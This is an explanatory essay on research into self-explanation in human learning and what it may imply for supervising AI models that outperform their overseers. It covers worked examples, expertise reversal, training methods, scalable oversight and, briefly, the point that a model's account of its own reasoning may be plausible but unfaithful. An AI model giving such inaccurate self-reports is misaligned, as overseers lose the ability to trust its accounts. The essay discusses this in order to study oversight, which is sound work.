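# What research on self-explanation in human learning predicts for supervising AI models that exceed human skill

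## The question, and the ideas needed to follow it

In the psychology of learning, self-explanation means making sense of new material by explaining it to oneself. A student who reads a solved physics problem and works out why each line follows from the one before is self-explaining. Psychologists have studied this habit since the 1980s. They have also studied solved problems as a teaching aid, and when aids that help beginners start to hinder people who already know the subject. The work concerns human students, many of them in mathematics and science, but it may also bear on how to train and check an AI system that does a task better than the people in charge of it.

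Much of what developers have deliberately taught language models has come from people. Developers collect demonstrations, which are solutions or actions a person has written out, and train the model to imitate them. They also ask people to judge the model's outputs and train it to produce more of what the judges prefer.

Both methods become inadequate once the model outperforms the people supervising it. A demonstration can show only what its author knew how to do. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model of the same name, argues that copying human reasoning limits a model to the level of the examples and keeps it from finding better approaches that no human would take. The limit is probably less strict than that, since a model that imitates thousands of people can combine knowledge that no one of them had. Still, nobody can write out a proof they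 cannot find. Judgement fails when the judge cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) starts from the case where no single expert can check an answer from end to end.

Researchers call this problem scalable oversight, a term whose focus has shifted from overseers' limited time to their limited skill. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes two definitions that show the change. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues meant using a limited amount of human oversight effectively. By 2022 Bowman and colleagues meant supervising "systems that potentially outperform us on most skills" that a task calls for. *Comprehension Audits* adds that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production.

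The theoretical work mostly assumes that a person can check an answer, perhaps with help, even if she could never have found it herself, as with a finished sudoku. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) objects that an AI's advantage probably lies less in computation than in having learned facts about the world that people have not, and concludes that learning should be central to the subject. If that is right, research on how people learn, and what helps them, is an obvious place to look. Teachers have always had students who outgrow their help, and psychologists have measured what happens to them. But these findings are about people, and whether each one carries over to a model is an open question that needs testing.

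### Learning from solved problems

A worked example is a problem that comes with its full solution, for a learner to study. Renkl (2023), in *Using Worked Examples for Ill-Structured Learning Content*, lists the usual parts as the problem, the solution steps and the final answer. For the problem 17 × 24, the steps might be to split 24 into 20 and 4, work out 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, and then add 340 + 68 = 408. Atkinson, Derry and colleagues (2000), in *Learning from Examples*, concede that the term has no precise definition, but describe its core as an expert's solution for the learner to study and emulate. That description would also fit a demonstration in AI training, and the analogy between students and models depends heavily on this resemblance.

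Those four steps don't include a reason for splitting the 24. A student who thinks "twenty-four seventeens are twenty seventeens and four more" has supplied one, and that thought is a self-explanation. Self-explanations add something that isn't on the page, and students produce them for themselves, so a teacher's explanation of the same step would not count, however good. Some students explain steps to themselves without being asked, but in experiments researchers usually prompt students with a question such as "why does this step work?"

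A harder test of such learning is transfer, which the National Research Council's *Learning and Transfer* (2000) defines as the ability to carry what one learned in one context into new ones. In practice, this means solving problems that differ from those the learner practised. The University of Delaware's *Definitions of Transfer* separates near transfer, between very similar contexts, from far transfer, between contexts that look unrelated. Solving 23 × 15 after studying 17 × 24 is near transfer, while seeing that the same method multiplies out (a + b)(c + d) is somewhat farther. Transfer can also be negative, when learning in one context harms performance in another. A student used to splitting the second number when multiplying might try it on 408 ÷ 24, add 408 ÷ 20 to 408 ÷ 4, and get 122.4 instead of 17.

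Expertise reversal is the finding that guidance which helps learners with little prior knowledge helps less, or does harm, when learners know more. Sweller, Ayres and colleagues (2003) describe both outcomes in *The expertise reversal effect*. "Expertise" can be modest in this literature. Kalyuga (2007), in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, uses the word to mean fluency in a specific class of tasks, so even a preschool child can be an expert at folding paper. "Harm" means that knowledgeable learners do worse with detailed guidance than they would have done with little of it, not necessarily that they end up knowing less than when they started.

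Kalyuga attributes the effect to limits on working memory, the small amount of new information a person can hold in mind at once. A learner who already has a way of doing the problem uses up some of that memory matching it against the method on the page. For example, someone who does 17 × 24 as 17 × 25 − 17 has the extra work of relating somebody else's four steps to their own method.

Studies of this kind report their results as effect sizes. An effect size is the difference between two groups' average scores in units of standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average. Suppose students who explained a text to themselves average 70 on a test, students who only read it average 65, and the standard deviation in each group is 10. Then

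d = (70 − 65) / 10 = 0.5

and the gap is half a standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen student who explained the text has about a 64 per cent chance of outscoring one who only read it. Where the two groups' spreads differ somewhat, researchers divide by a pooled figure. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, prefers a close relative, Hedges' g, which corrects the tendency of d to overstate effects in small samples. With 20 students in each group, the 0.5 shrinks to 0.49.

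The statistician Jacob Cohen suggested calling a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Lakens calls these values arbitrary, and Kraft (2020), in *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*, points out that effects Cohen would have called small are large compared with what most interventions achieve in the field. AI papers usually report the percentage of problems a model solves, and a d from a classroom can't easily be converted into that percentage. We can therefore compare students and models on the direction of an effect and the point at which it reverses, but hardly on its size.

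### Three ways to train a model on 17 × 24

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and samples the next token from those probabilities. These probabilities define the model's policy, a probability distribution over everything the model might write, and training changes that policy. For arithmetic, much of the text that matters is the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer.

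To train a model by imitation, developers start from a human solution such as the four steps above. They give the model the problem and raise the probability of the first token the human wrote. Then they add that token to the input, raise the probability of the human's second token, and so on. The model gets a correction at every token, which is a rich signal, but on text it didn't write. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of recent training methods, explains that as a result the model has practised continuing only correct beginnings, and it drifts once its own text goes wrong. If it writes 17 × 4 = 58, flawless demonstrations don't show what to do next.

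Reinforcement learning starts from the model's own attempts, such as several tries at 17 × 24. A verifier is any procedure that can check whether an output is correct, such as an answer key, a unit test for code or a proof checker. Here it compares each final answer with 408 and returns a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Training then makes the tokens of better attempts more likely and those of worse attempts less likely. The method in *DeepSeek-R1* scores each attempt relative to its group by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation, which is close to how an effect size is calculated. If two attempts out of four reach 408, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right attempts score +1 and the wrong ones −1. If all four fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing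 from the comparison.

This kind of training is on-policy, which means that the model learns from outputs sampled from its current version. Because the answer key contains only the number 408, an attempt that computes 17 × 25 − 17 earns the same reward as one that follows the textbook, so the model doesn't have to use a human method. Developers have used such rewards to build thinking models, which write long reasoning, with checking and backtracking, before they answer. However, this training needs problems with checkable answers, and it gives only one number as feedback for what may be hundreds of tokens. An older form of reinforcement learning replaces the verifier with a second model, which learns to predict how people rank the first model's outputs and provides the rewards. This form works for essays as well as sums, but it depends on human judgment and is subject to its limits.

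A model can also write the material it learns from. In one version, developers show the model a problem and its answer, such as 17 × 24 and 408, have it write reasoning that leads from one to the other, and train it on that reasoning. This reasoning is an answer-conditioned explanation, and *ExPO* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds a training method around it.

Another version, self-distillation, uses two copies of the same model. The student copy sees only 17 × 24 and writes an attempt. The teacher copy also sees the reference solution. It writes no attempt of its own, but gives the probabilities it would have assigned at each token of the student's. Where the student has written "17 × 4 =" and favours 58, the teacher puts most of its probability on 68, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. So the model gets a correction at every token, as in imitation,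 but on text it wrote itself. The solution is called privileged information because it is available in training but not when people use the model. Robert and Qader stress that the teacher has more information than the student but is no stronger.

### Two meanings of "self-explanation"

AI researchers use the word "self-explanation" for two different things. Suppose a model writes that 17 × 24 equals 17 × 20 plus 17 × 4. This is a claim about arithmetic, which anyone can check by working it out. If the model also writes that it reached 408 by splitting the 24 into 20 and 4, that is a claim about the model. It could be false even if the arithmetic is correct, for instance if the model recalled the answer from memory instead. Only the first claim is a self-explanation in the psychologists' sense. The second is a self-report, an account of the model's own behaviour or of how it reached an output.

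Zhou and colleagues use "self-explanation" much as psychologists do, to mean reasoning about a problem whose answer the model already has. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) instead use it for a model's accounts of its own decisions. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) also uses it in this second sense, and its "self-explanation training" concerns how well a model's explanations match its behaviour.

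Self-reports may not be true. Herrewijnen and colleagues distinguish a plausible explanation, which convinces people, from a faithful one, which accurately reflects how the model reached its decision. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests faithfulness by whether reading the explanation makes an observer better at predicting what the model will do on related inputs. For example, if a model faithfully reports that it splits the second number and drops the carry, a reader should be able to predict its wrong answer to 17 × 36.

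A chain of thought can be both reasoning about the material and a self-report. A model's working for 17 × 24 is about the multiplication, but it also serves as a self-report when an overseer reads it for signs of how the model reached its answer. Studies of students mostly measure whether explaining helps the person who explains, so they give little reason to trust or distrust what a model writes about itself.

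### The model as learner and the overseer as learner

A model's overseer is the person or system that judges its outputs, and a human overseer must also learn. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of an explanation for a medical diagnosis, which a lay reader may find convincing because of its technical vocabulary, while a doctor notices that the reasoning is flawed. To check a stronger system, a person has to learn enough about the subject to notice such flaws. Some researchers already treat this as a teaching problem. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) treats the human as a pupil who must learn how a robot will behave, and draws on classroom research for teaching methods, including self-explanation.

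Of the two learners, the model is the expert and its overseer is the novice. If expertise reversal holds for models at all, a model that already multiplies well in its own way may gain little from a human's four steps, or may do worse with them. The same research suggests that the overseer will need more step-by-step guidance as the model gets further ahead of her. Removing human demonstrations from training could therefore improve the model's work but leave the overseer with reasoning she cannot follow.

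## Students who explained physics examples to themselves

In *Self-Explanations* (1989), Chi, Bassok and colleagues followed eight people as they taught themselves Newtonian mechanics from a university textbook. Several other groups soon repeated the study's design.

The eight students had answered a campus advertisement. None had taken physics at college, though seven had studied some at school, and the researchers chose people with a range of grades. Each spent between 8 and 29 hours on the material, over several weeks. They worked through three background chapters, on measurement, vectors and motion in a straight line, and had to answer the questions on each chapter correctly before going on. Then they read a chapter on forces and Newton's laws and passed a test on it. After that, they studied three worked examples from the same chapter: a block hanging from strings, a block on a slope,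 and a pulley.

The examples left a good deal out. In the first, a block hangs by a string from a knot held up by two more strings. Early in the solution, students are told to treat the knot as the body on which the forces act, but not why. The missing reason is that all three forces meet at the knot, and since it isn't moving they must add up to zero. A student who doesn't work this out can still copy the equations that follow, but will probably struggle when the next problem looks different.

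Students thought aloud as they studied each example. The researchers split the transcripts into single ideas and sorted them into three categories. A remark counted as an explanation if it contained something substantive about the physics. Remarks about understanding, such as "I can see now how they did it", counted as monitoring. Paraphrases, bits of arithmetic and comments such as "I'm going to reread it" went into the third category. Afterwards the students worked without feedback on 12 problems designed to resemble the examples and seven harder ones from the end of the chapter. The researchers split the group in half by score.

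| Average per student | Four better solvers | Four weaker solvers |
|---|---|---|
| Score on problems like the examples | 96% | 62% |
| Score on end-of-chapter problems | 68% | 30% |
| Physics explanations per example | 15.9 | 4.3 |
| Remarks admitting a failure to understand, per example | 9.3 | 1.1 |
| Minutes spent on each example | 13 | 7.4 |
| Components of Newton's laws stated before the examples (of 12) | 5.5 | 5.5 |
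| New components stated while studying the examples | 3.0 | 0.25 |

The two groups also gave different kinds of explanation. Nearly all of the better solvers' explanations gave a condition, consequence, purpose or meaning for a step, while about a third of the weaker solvers' explanations only put the diagram into words. One weaker solver, explaining the pulley equation *T − mg = ma*, said that the acceleration was due to gravity. A better solver described the equation as adding the forces "together and seeing if there is anything left over", which is roughly what Newton's second law means.

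The better solvers said they were lost more often than the weaker solvers did. Three of the four better solvers said so at the line about the knot, and none of the weaker ones did. The weaker solvers mostly thought they understood, so they had no reason to stop and explain the example to themselves. When they later got stuck on a problem, they reread about 13 lines of the example at a time, apparently looking for something to copy, while the better solvers checked a line or two.

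### Why the physics study could not show cause

These results don't show that explaining the examples caused the higher scores. The researchers divided the students by score afterwards, so although the two halves knew Newton's laws equally well at the start, they could have differed in other things that go with being good at physics problems, such as general ability, interest or fluency in algebra. Understanding could also have led to more explaining, since a student who already follows the physics has more to say about it.

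The group was also small, with only eight students. The number of explanations a student gave correlated at 0.76 with success on the problems that resembled the examples, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.95, or from hardly any relationship to a nearly perfect one. One of the four better solvers didn't fit the pattern well and did much of the explaining later, while solving problems.

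Other researchers found the same correlation in students learning programming, algebra and the physics of a laboratory instrument. This makes the correlation more believable, but to find its cause, researchers have to decide which students explain rather than leave that choice to the students.

### Asking for the explanations

Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994), in *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, decided which of 24 eighth-grade pupils would explain a text to themselves. The text was a 101-sentence passage on the human circulatory system from a school biology textbook, with each sentence on its own sheet of paper. Fourteen pupils had to explain aloud what each sentence meant to them. At 22 places the experimenter also asked them what a particular part of the system was for. The other ten read the passage twice, without prompts.

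All the pupils took a test before and after reading the text. Some answers were in the text word for word. Others had to be inferred, such as why a hole in the wall between the two sides of the heart would make oxygen delivery less efficient. The prompted pupils' scores rose by 32 percentage points and the others' by 22. On the two hardest kinds of question, the prompted pupils gained 22.6 points and the others 12.5. The prompted group had slightly higher scores on a standard school achievement test, but its advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for those scores. Among the prompted pupils, the five with the highest achievement scores and the five with the lowest gained about the same.

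The researchers also used what each pupil said and drew to reconstruct the pupil's mental model, or picture of how the circulatory system works. Blood makes two loops, one from the heart to the lungs and back, and one from the heart to the body and back. Eight of the 14 prompted pupils ended with this full picture, compared with two of the nine unprompted pupils who hadn't started with it.

This is much better evidence of cause than the physics study, though the treatment did more than prompt pupils to explain. Many of the hard questions depended on knowing what a part was for, and the experimenter had asked the prompted pupils about the function of parts 22 times. Some of their advantage may have come from having their attention directed to the right things. Chi and colleagues also compared the four prompted pupils who explained most with four who explained little. All four in the first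 group reached the correct model, compared with one in the second. But the pupils chose how much to say, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one from 1989.

### Filling gaps and repairing a faulty model

There are two main accounts of how explaining might help. The first is that it fills gaps in the text. The pupils read that a wall called the septum divides the heart lengthwise, and that the right side pumps blood to the lungs and the left side to the rest of the body. The passage didn't give the wall's purpose, but one pupil said that the septum is there "so that the blood doesn't get mixed up". She could then use that idea to work out what a hole in the septum would do.

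The physics examples had similar gaps. VanLehn, Jones and Chi worked out in 1992 that the textbook contained only 50 to 60 per cent of the rules a student needed for such problems, so students had to construct the rest. *The Content of Self-Explanations*, which further analyses what the physics students said, concludes that explaining the examples gave them new general knowledge that helped complete their understanding of the principles. In *Modeling the Self-explanation Effect with Cascade 3*, VanLehn, Jones and Chi report that Cascade, a computer program that learns new rules of physics, reproduced the main findings that more explaining goes with more learning and with fewer and shorter looks back at the examples. This simulation offers some support because it shows that a mechanism could produce the pattern, but it doesn't show that students use that mechanism.

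The second account is repair, in which the learner starts with a wrong picture of the subject and corrects it. One pupil first believed that blood went from the heart to the lungs and then straight to the rest of the body. After reading that oxygenated blood returns to the left atrium of the heart, he explained to the experimenter that the blood "has to go back to the heart" before going anywhere else. By the end he had the correct two-loop model. He was the only one of the four pupils in the low-explaining comparison group to reach it, so one explanation at the right moment may help as much as many others.

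Students don't always repair a wrong belief when they learn the correct account. Chi and colleagues retell the case of a student who had read about blood clots and could correctly explain that platelets form a scab over a cut. When asked for his own theory, he said that the cut vessel dies and the heart stops sending blood to it. He had learned the textbook account without giving up his old one. The researchers suspect that small, sentence-by-sentence explanations work better than complete ones because they confront the old belief with a specific new fact. Bisra (2020), in *Inducing self-explanation*, adds that people notice no conflict when their wrong picture is coherent enough to explain everything to their own satisfaction.

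About a quarter of the explanations in both studies were wrong, and this did no visible harm. Saying a wrong idea out loud may even help, because the next sentence the student reads can then contradict it. This is only a conjecture, and it depends on that next sentence being true.

### What 69 comparisons found

Samples of eight students and 24 pupils are too small to show how general an effect is. In 2018 Bisra and four colleagues published a meta-analysis, which combines the effect sizes from many experiments into a weighted average. They found 69 comparisons between people who were prompted or instructed to self-explain and people who were not, with 5,917 learners in total. The average effect was g = 0.55, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.65.

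The individual results varied far more than chance would produce. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023), a summary for teachers, breaks them down.

| What the learners did | g | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| **By type of prompt** | | |
| Say what a concept means | 0.87 | 13 |
| Explain a part of the material, such as a paragraph | 0.68 | 12 |
| Justify someone else's choice | 0.43 | 8 |
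| Justify their own choice | 0.42 | 20 |
| Explain their own planning or performance (metacognitive) | 0.19 | 3 |
| **By task** | | |
| Study a text | 0.79 | 14 |
| Solve problems | 0.48 | 20 |
| Study worked examples | 0.36 | 8 |

The differences between tasks were not statistically significant, so the gap between 0.79 and 0.36 may be due to chance. Still, it is odd that the smallest of the three figures is for worked examples, where this research began, and some other studies suggest that prompts may add nothing to a worked example. The differences between types of prompt were significant, but the clearest was between prompts about concepts and metacognitive prompts, and only three studies used metacognitive prompts.

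The low figure for metacognitive prompts makes some sense, because they ask learners to talk about themselves instead of the material. The responses are closer to what AI researchers would call self-reports. Rittle-Johnson, Loehr and Durkin (2017), in *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning*, don't count a student's account of their method as self-explanation, on the grounds that it involves no inference and typically has no effect on learning.

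Research is less clear on how closely a prompt should steer the learner. Bisra ran an online experiment with 126 people, who read short passages with general prompts, prompts about specific content, or no prompts. The group with general prompts did best on short-answer questions about the passage, but the three groups recalled about the same amount. General prompts may have helped more on the questions because only learners know where their own gaps are, and a specific prompt may direct them to something else.

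Geography made more difference than most of the factors the researchers expected to matter. Six studies from East Asia averaged an effect of 1.91 standard deviations, while those from North America and Europe averaged 0.53 and 0.48. For students outside East Asia, about half a standard deviation is a slightly better guess than 0.55.

### Explanations from the student and from the teacher

If explaining helps only by filling gaps, it shouldn't matter who fills them. A teacher could write "because all three forces meet there" beside the line about the knot, and a student who read it would learn as much as one who worked it out. Hausmann and VanLehn call this the coverage hypothesis. The early studies couldn't test it because, as LearnLab's *Hausmann Study* points out, they compared explaining with no explanation at all. Any benefit could have come from producing the explanation, from its content,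 or from both. LearnLab's preliminary results favoured students who produced their own explanations.

The meta-analysis found similar results. Learners who self-explained had an advantage of 0.67 over learners who got nothing extra, across 41 studies. Their advantage over learners who received a ready-made explanation was 0.35, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.53. If only the content of an explanation mattered, this second advantage should be near zero. It is about half the first, which suggests that a supplied explanation gives learners perhaps half the benefit and that producing one gives them the rest. This is a rough estimate, because only six studies made the second comparison and they weren't the same studies as the 41.

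Individual experiments have produced different results. Cho and Jonassen found that supplied explanations worked as well as students' own, and that students did best when they compared the two. De Koning and colleagues found no difference on tests of memory and transfer, but students given explanations did better on questions that required inference. Schworm and Renkl found that students who could call up a ready-made explanation whenever they wanted learned less than students who had only the prompts, probably because the first group put less effort into explaining.

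Good teaching can also make the prompts redundant. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues describe two studies in which children first received a lesson on what the equals sign means. Prompts to self-explain then added nothing, presumably because the lesson already contained the inferences the children would have made. The researchers doubt this would hold for topics like dividing fractions, where a child who understands the idea may still be unable to invent the method.

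Prior knowledge probably matters too. LearnLab's *Does learning from examples improved tutored problem solving?* predicts that under-prepared students will find explaining too hard and will learn more from being given an explanation, though the team had not yet finished the analysis. The idea is closely related to expertise reversal.

### Time, classrooms and delay

Explaining takes time, so students who explain may learn more only because they study for longer. In the physics study, the better solvers spent nearly twice as long on each example. Chi and colleagues replied that this just raises the question of what those students were doing with the time, and that students differed so much in what they said that time alone is an implausible explanation. Their reply is reasonable, but the study doesn't show what the weaker solvers would have learned from another six minutes on each example.

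In 1994 the researchers tried to equalize study time by having the unprompted pupils read the passage twice, but the prompted pupils still took longer, averaging 2 hours and 5 minutes against 1 hour and 6 minutes. The unprompted pupils gained more per hour of study, about 20 points against 15. This comparison somewhat understates the benefit of explaining, since the first points are usually the easiest to gain and a second hour of rereading would probably have added fewer. Bisra adds that pupils who needed longer came back for another session, which complicates the comparison because spreading study over several days helps people remember.

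Later experiments only partly settle how much of the benefit comes from extra time. In the meta-analysis, the average effect was 0.72 in studies where the explaining group took longer and 0.41 in studies where the groups took equal time. The difference wasn't significant, only five studies had equal times, and the information was missing in 47 cases. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues, who pooled experiments in mathematics alone, found that the benefit did not depend on whether the groups had comparable time, although they sometimes had to infer the times from a paper's description. They also describe a direct test in which one group of children explained while another used the time to solve extra problems. The children who explained did modestly better on some measures. Extra time probably accounts for some of the benefit, and a student with an hour to spare might do nearly as well with more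 practice.

In mathematics, prompts brought small to moderate improvements on same-day tests of how well students carried out a procedure, understood the concepts behind it, and adapted it to new kinds of problem. These results are also weaker because there is much less evidence that the gains last or that they occur in ordinary classrooms with ordinary course material. One of Rittle-Johnson's experiments found a benefit two weeks later, but it used one-to-one tutoring, which few classrooms can offer.

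The same-day effects were stronger when researchers trained students to explain or gave them part of an explanation to complete. Without such help, prompting can hurt learning, and in two of the classroom studies, both with university students, the prompted groups scored lower than the others. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues advise teachers to design prompts that don't distract from other important content, since a student who is busy explaining one thing may learn less about the rest.

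## Children asked to explain an answer they were told was right

The pupils who read about the heart often explained it wrongly, but the text was true. In 1995 Robert Siegler, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, published an experiment in which children explained answers, some of which were false.

The children were five years old, and the task was number conservation, which the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget made famous. An adult shows a child two rows of tokens, equal in number and length. Once the child agrees that the rows have the same number, the adult spreads out one row and asks whether they still do. Children under six or seven tend to say the longer row has more, according to *Evidence for an inhibitory-control theory of the reasoning brain*. Piaget thought they overcame this error by realizing that an action can be undone. Pushing the tokens back together would restore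 the original row, so spreading them out can't have added any.

Siegler gave four training sessions to children who had failed a pretest on these problems. All the children received feedback on their answers. The first group received only feedback, the second also had to explain their own reasoning, and the third also had to explain the experimenter's reasoning. In the third group, each child answered a problem and heard the correct answer, and then the experimenter asked, "How do you think I knew that?" (Siegler, 2003, *Implications of Cognitive Science Research for Mathematics Education*).

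Over the four sessions, the children who explained the experimenter's answers got 62 per cent of the problems right, compared with 49 per cent for those who had only feedback and 48 per cent for those who explained their own reasoning. The one-point gap between the last two groups is too small to mean anything, so explaining their own reasoning apparently added nothing to the feedback. Isegoria's *Being asked to explain the experimenter's reasoning produced considerably more learning* (2021) takes these figures from another blog, The Bulletproof Musician, rather than from the original paper. Siegler's later account gives no percentages but also says that asking children this young to explain the experimenter's answers helps them. The figures cover only the training sessions and don't show how much the children remembered later.

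Two of the three groups explained something aloud and all three had feedback, so neither talking nor feedback can account for the result. One group explained their own reasoning, and the other explained the experimenter's. A five-year-old who fails at conservation and explains her own reasoning will often defend a mistake, for example by saying that one row sticks out further. Children in that group got 48 per cent of the problems right, so about half of their explanations must have supported a wrong answer. A child asked how the experimenter knew has to find a reason for a right answer, such as that nobody added any tokens.

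Correctness wasn't the only difference. Asking about another person's thinking also invites a child to look at the problem from a different point of view. A commenter on Isegoria's page suggested that the question led the children to concentrate on pleasing the adult. They might have learned which answers the adult counted as right without understanding why, and the percentages alone don't show whether they did.

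This finding is also in some tension with the meta-analysis of 69 comparisons, in which learners gained about as much from justifying their own choices as from justifying someone else's. If explaining one's own answers were generally useless, those learners should have gained almost nothing from it. Perhaps they were right more often than the children were. A student who gets most problems right is mostly explaining correct answers when she justifies her own, so she would benefit for the same reason as the children who explained the experimenter's.

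Siegler argues that his question combines the advantages of two styles of teaching. Children have to work out the logic for themselves, as in discovery learning, but they spend less time on wrong lines of reasoning because they already know the correct answer. A teacher can also ask the question about almost any conclusion. Zhou and colleagues train models on answer-conditioned explanations, which are produced in much the same way.

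### Explaining why a wrong answer is wrong

Siegler later tested whether children should explain mistakes as well. The topic was the equals sign, which many third and fourth graders read as an instruction to add. The answer to 3 + 4 + 5 = __ + 5 is 7, but most of them write 12, the total of the numbers before the sign, or 17, the total of all the numbers.

Siegler randomly assigned children to three groups. The first explained why correct answers were correct and why incorrect answers were incorrect, the second explained only the correct answers, and a control group solved problems and received feedback. The first group learned more than the second and did much better on problems that looked different from the ones they had practised. Siegler reports no scores, so the size of the benefit is unclear. But children who had only learned what an adult wanted to hear would probably not have done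 so well on unfamiliar-looking problems, which makes the suggestion on Isegoria's page a little less likely. Siegler adds that Japanese teachers often ask for both kinds of explanation and that their pupils do very well in mathematics, although Japanese and American schooling differ in many other ways.

LearnLab's *Corrective self-explanation* proposes that students who work out what is wrong with a method are more likely to stop using it. It also suggests that explaining the mistake makes the correct idea easier to form, because the student has to identify the feature of the problem that the method ignores. For the wrong answer 17, that feature is the position of the equals sign.

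The first of these proposals fits another of Siegler's findings about children's arithmetic. A six-year-old given the same sum on different occasions may count up from one, count up from the larger number, or remember the answer. Children keep using slow and inaccurate methods for years after mastering better ones. So learning a correct method doesn't remove the incorrect one, much as the student who could explain blood clotting from the textbook still believed his own theory of it. A child who has explained only why 7 is right may go back to adding up all the numbers when a problem looks unfamiliar.

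Rittle-Johnson (2006) used the same kind of problem with 85 children aged 8 to 11. She taught some of them a procedure and left others to invent one, and in each group she asked only some of the children to explain. The children who explained were better at learning and remembering a correct procedure. They also did better on transfer problems, whether or not they had been taught a procedure. But they improved no more than the others on a separate test of concepts. They may have learned to adapt a method without understanding equality any better, or the test may have missed what they understood.

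The benefit isn't dependable even for this one topic. DeCaro and Rittle-Johnson (2012) gave problems such as 3 + 5 = 4 + __ to 159 children in second through fourth grade and found that prompts to explain improved learning no more than extra practice did. Children did benefit from trying the problems before the lesson instead of after it. They judged their own competence more accurately and tried a wider variety of methods.

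McEldoon, Durkin and Rittle-Johnson (2012) point out that learners in these experiments draw inferences from material they know to be correct or incorrect. That knowledge probably matters a great deal, because a child who explains why the answer 17 is wrong is still explaining something true. Many of Siegler's five-year-olds, by contrast, were giving reasons for something false, and they learned no more than children who gave no reasons.

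### Facts that break a rule

*The Hazards of Explanation* (Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder, 2013) describes two experiments in which explaining facts made people learn them less well in some conditions, even though all the facts were correct.

In the first experiment, 240 undergraduates and other people from the Berkeley campus community had to learn to sort ten imaginary vehicles into two categories, Dax and Kez. Each vehicle's description listed five features. One was a colour unique to that vehicle. Another was a clue about climate. For example, a Dax might drive on glaciers or have heavy insulation, and a Kez might drive in jungles or have light insulation. The transmission, seat covers and number of doors were irrelevant. Participants could therefore memorize the ten colours or notice that Daxes suit cold places and Kezes suit hot ones.

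For some participants, the climate rule always worked. For the others, the researchers swapped the climate clues of two vehicles in each round, so the rule put two of the ten in the wrong category. The colours were reliable for everyone.

Participants had up to ten seconds to classify a vehicle. They then saw the right category and studied the description for seven more seconds, while half had to explain aloud why the vehicle might be in that category and the other half said whatever they were thinking. Everyone repeated the ten vehicles until they classified all ten correctly in one round or had done 15 rounds.

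When the rule had exceptions, 52 per cent of the people who explained never managed a perfect round, compared with 25 per cent of those who thought aloud. Someone who relied on the climate rule would have got eight out of ten every time. In tests afterwards, the people who explained made fewer errors than the others when shown only a climate clue (d = 0.40) and more errors when shown only a colour (d = 0.31). This was true even of those who had studied vehicles with no exceptions. They too had learned less about the individual vehicles, but it didn't slow them down because the rule was enough.

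In the second experiment, 164 participants studied descriptions of ten people, rather than vehicles, and had to learn who often gave to charity and who rarely did. Each person had a unique picture and name. Giving followed patterns in age and personality, so that in one version older and more introverted people gave often. When the patterns were misleading, each had two exceptions. Half the participants explained each person's behaviour as they studied it. The other half expected to explain it later, so they too had reason to think it could be explained. All participants went through the ten descriptions five times.

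| Effect of explaining | Pattern with no exceptions | Pattern with two exceptions in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles: rounds needed to learn all ten | Slightly fewer, not statistically significant (d = 0.26) | More (d = 0.38) |
| Charity: errors while learning | No significant difference (d = 0.08) | More (d = 0.54) |

In the charity study, the extra errors were mainly about the individuals who broke the patterns. The gap on these individuals had appeared by the second round and remained in the fifth, although by then participants had received the correct answer for every person several times.

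These comparisons are better controlled than most in this field. In the vehicle study, both groups talked and both had seven seconds with each description, so the extra study time that complicated the earlier experiments isn't a problem here. The evidence on what participants were thinking is weaker, because a computer error destroyed nearly all the voice recordings and the researchers had to infer people's reasoning from the tests and from what they typed afterwards. The typed answers do support their interpretation, since people who had explained the vehicles were more likely than the others to mention climate and less likely to mention colour.

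### Mechanisms that crowd out evidence

Deanna Kuhn and Jonathan Katz had already reported a different kind of harm in their 2009 paper *Are self-explanations always beneficial?* They asked students to explain claims about cause and effect. According to Williams and colleagues, those students were afterwards more likely to defend such claims by describing a possible mechanism, and they ignored evidence about whether the supposed cause and effect were correlated.

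Suppose a child believes that music makes plants grow. She could test this by comparing plants that have music with plants that don't, or she could think of a way it might work, perhaps that the vibrations loosen the soil. Kuhn and Katz's results suggest that practice in explaining makes the second response more likely. This is a problem because people can invent a mechanism for almost anything, including false claims. In this study, students who explained did worse than students who hadn't.

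In other experiments, explaining improved one kind of learning but harmed another. Needham and Begg had people either explain or memorize the solutions to riddle-like problems. Those who explained were better at solving new problems of the same form but remembered the original examples less well. Berthold and colleagues found that a prompt about concepts improved students' understanding of them but made students worse at carrying out the procedure. A teacher might happily accept these moderate losses, but a test of only one kind of learning can give a misleading picture of whether explaining helped.

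### Why explaining favours broad patterns

Williams and Lombrozo (2010), in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, propose a single cause for both the benefits and the harms of explaining. They start from a view in philosophy that a good explanation shows how a particular fact fits a general pattern. "Because it's blue" is a poor answer to why a vehicle is a Dax, even if colour perfectly predicts the category, while "because it's built for the cold" sounds much better. People who have to answer "why?" therefore look for a rule like the one about climate, and they are reluctant to give it up once they have found it. In Williams and Lombrozo's earlier experiments, people who explained were more likely to discover a pattern that covered many cases, even when a different pattern was easier to notice.

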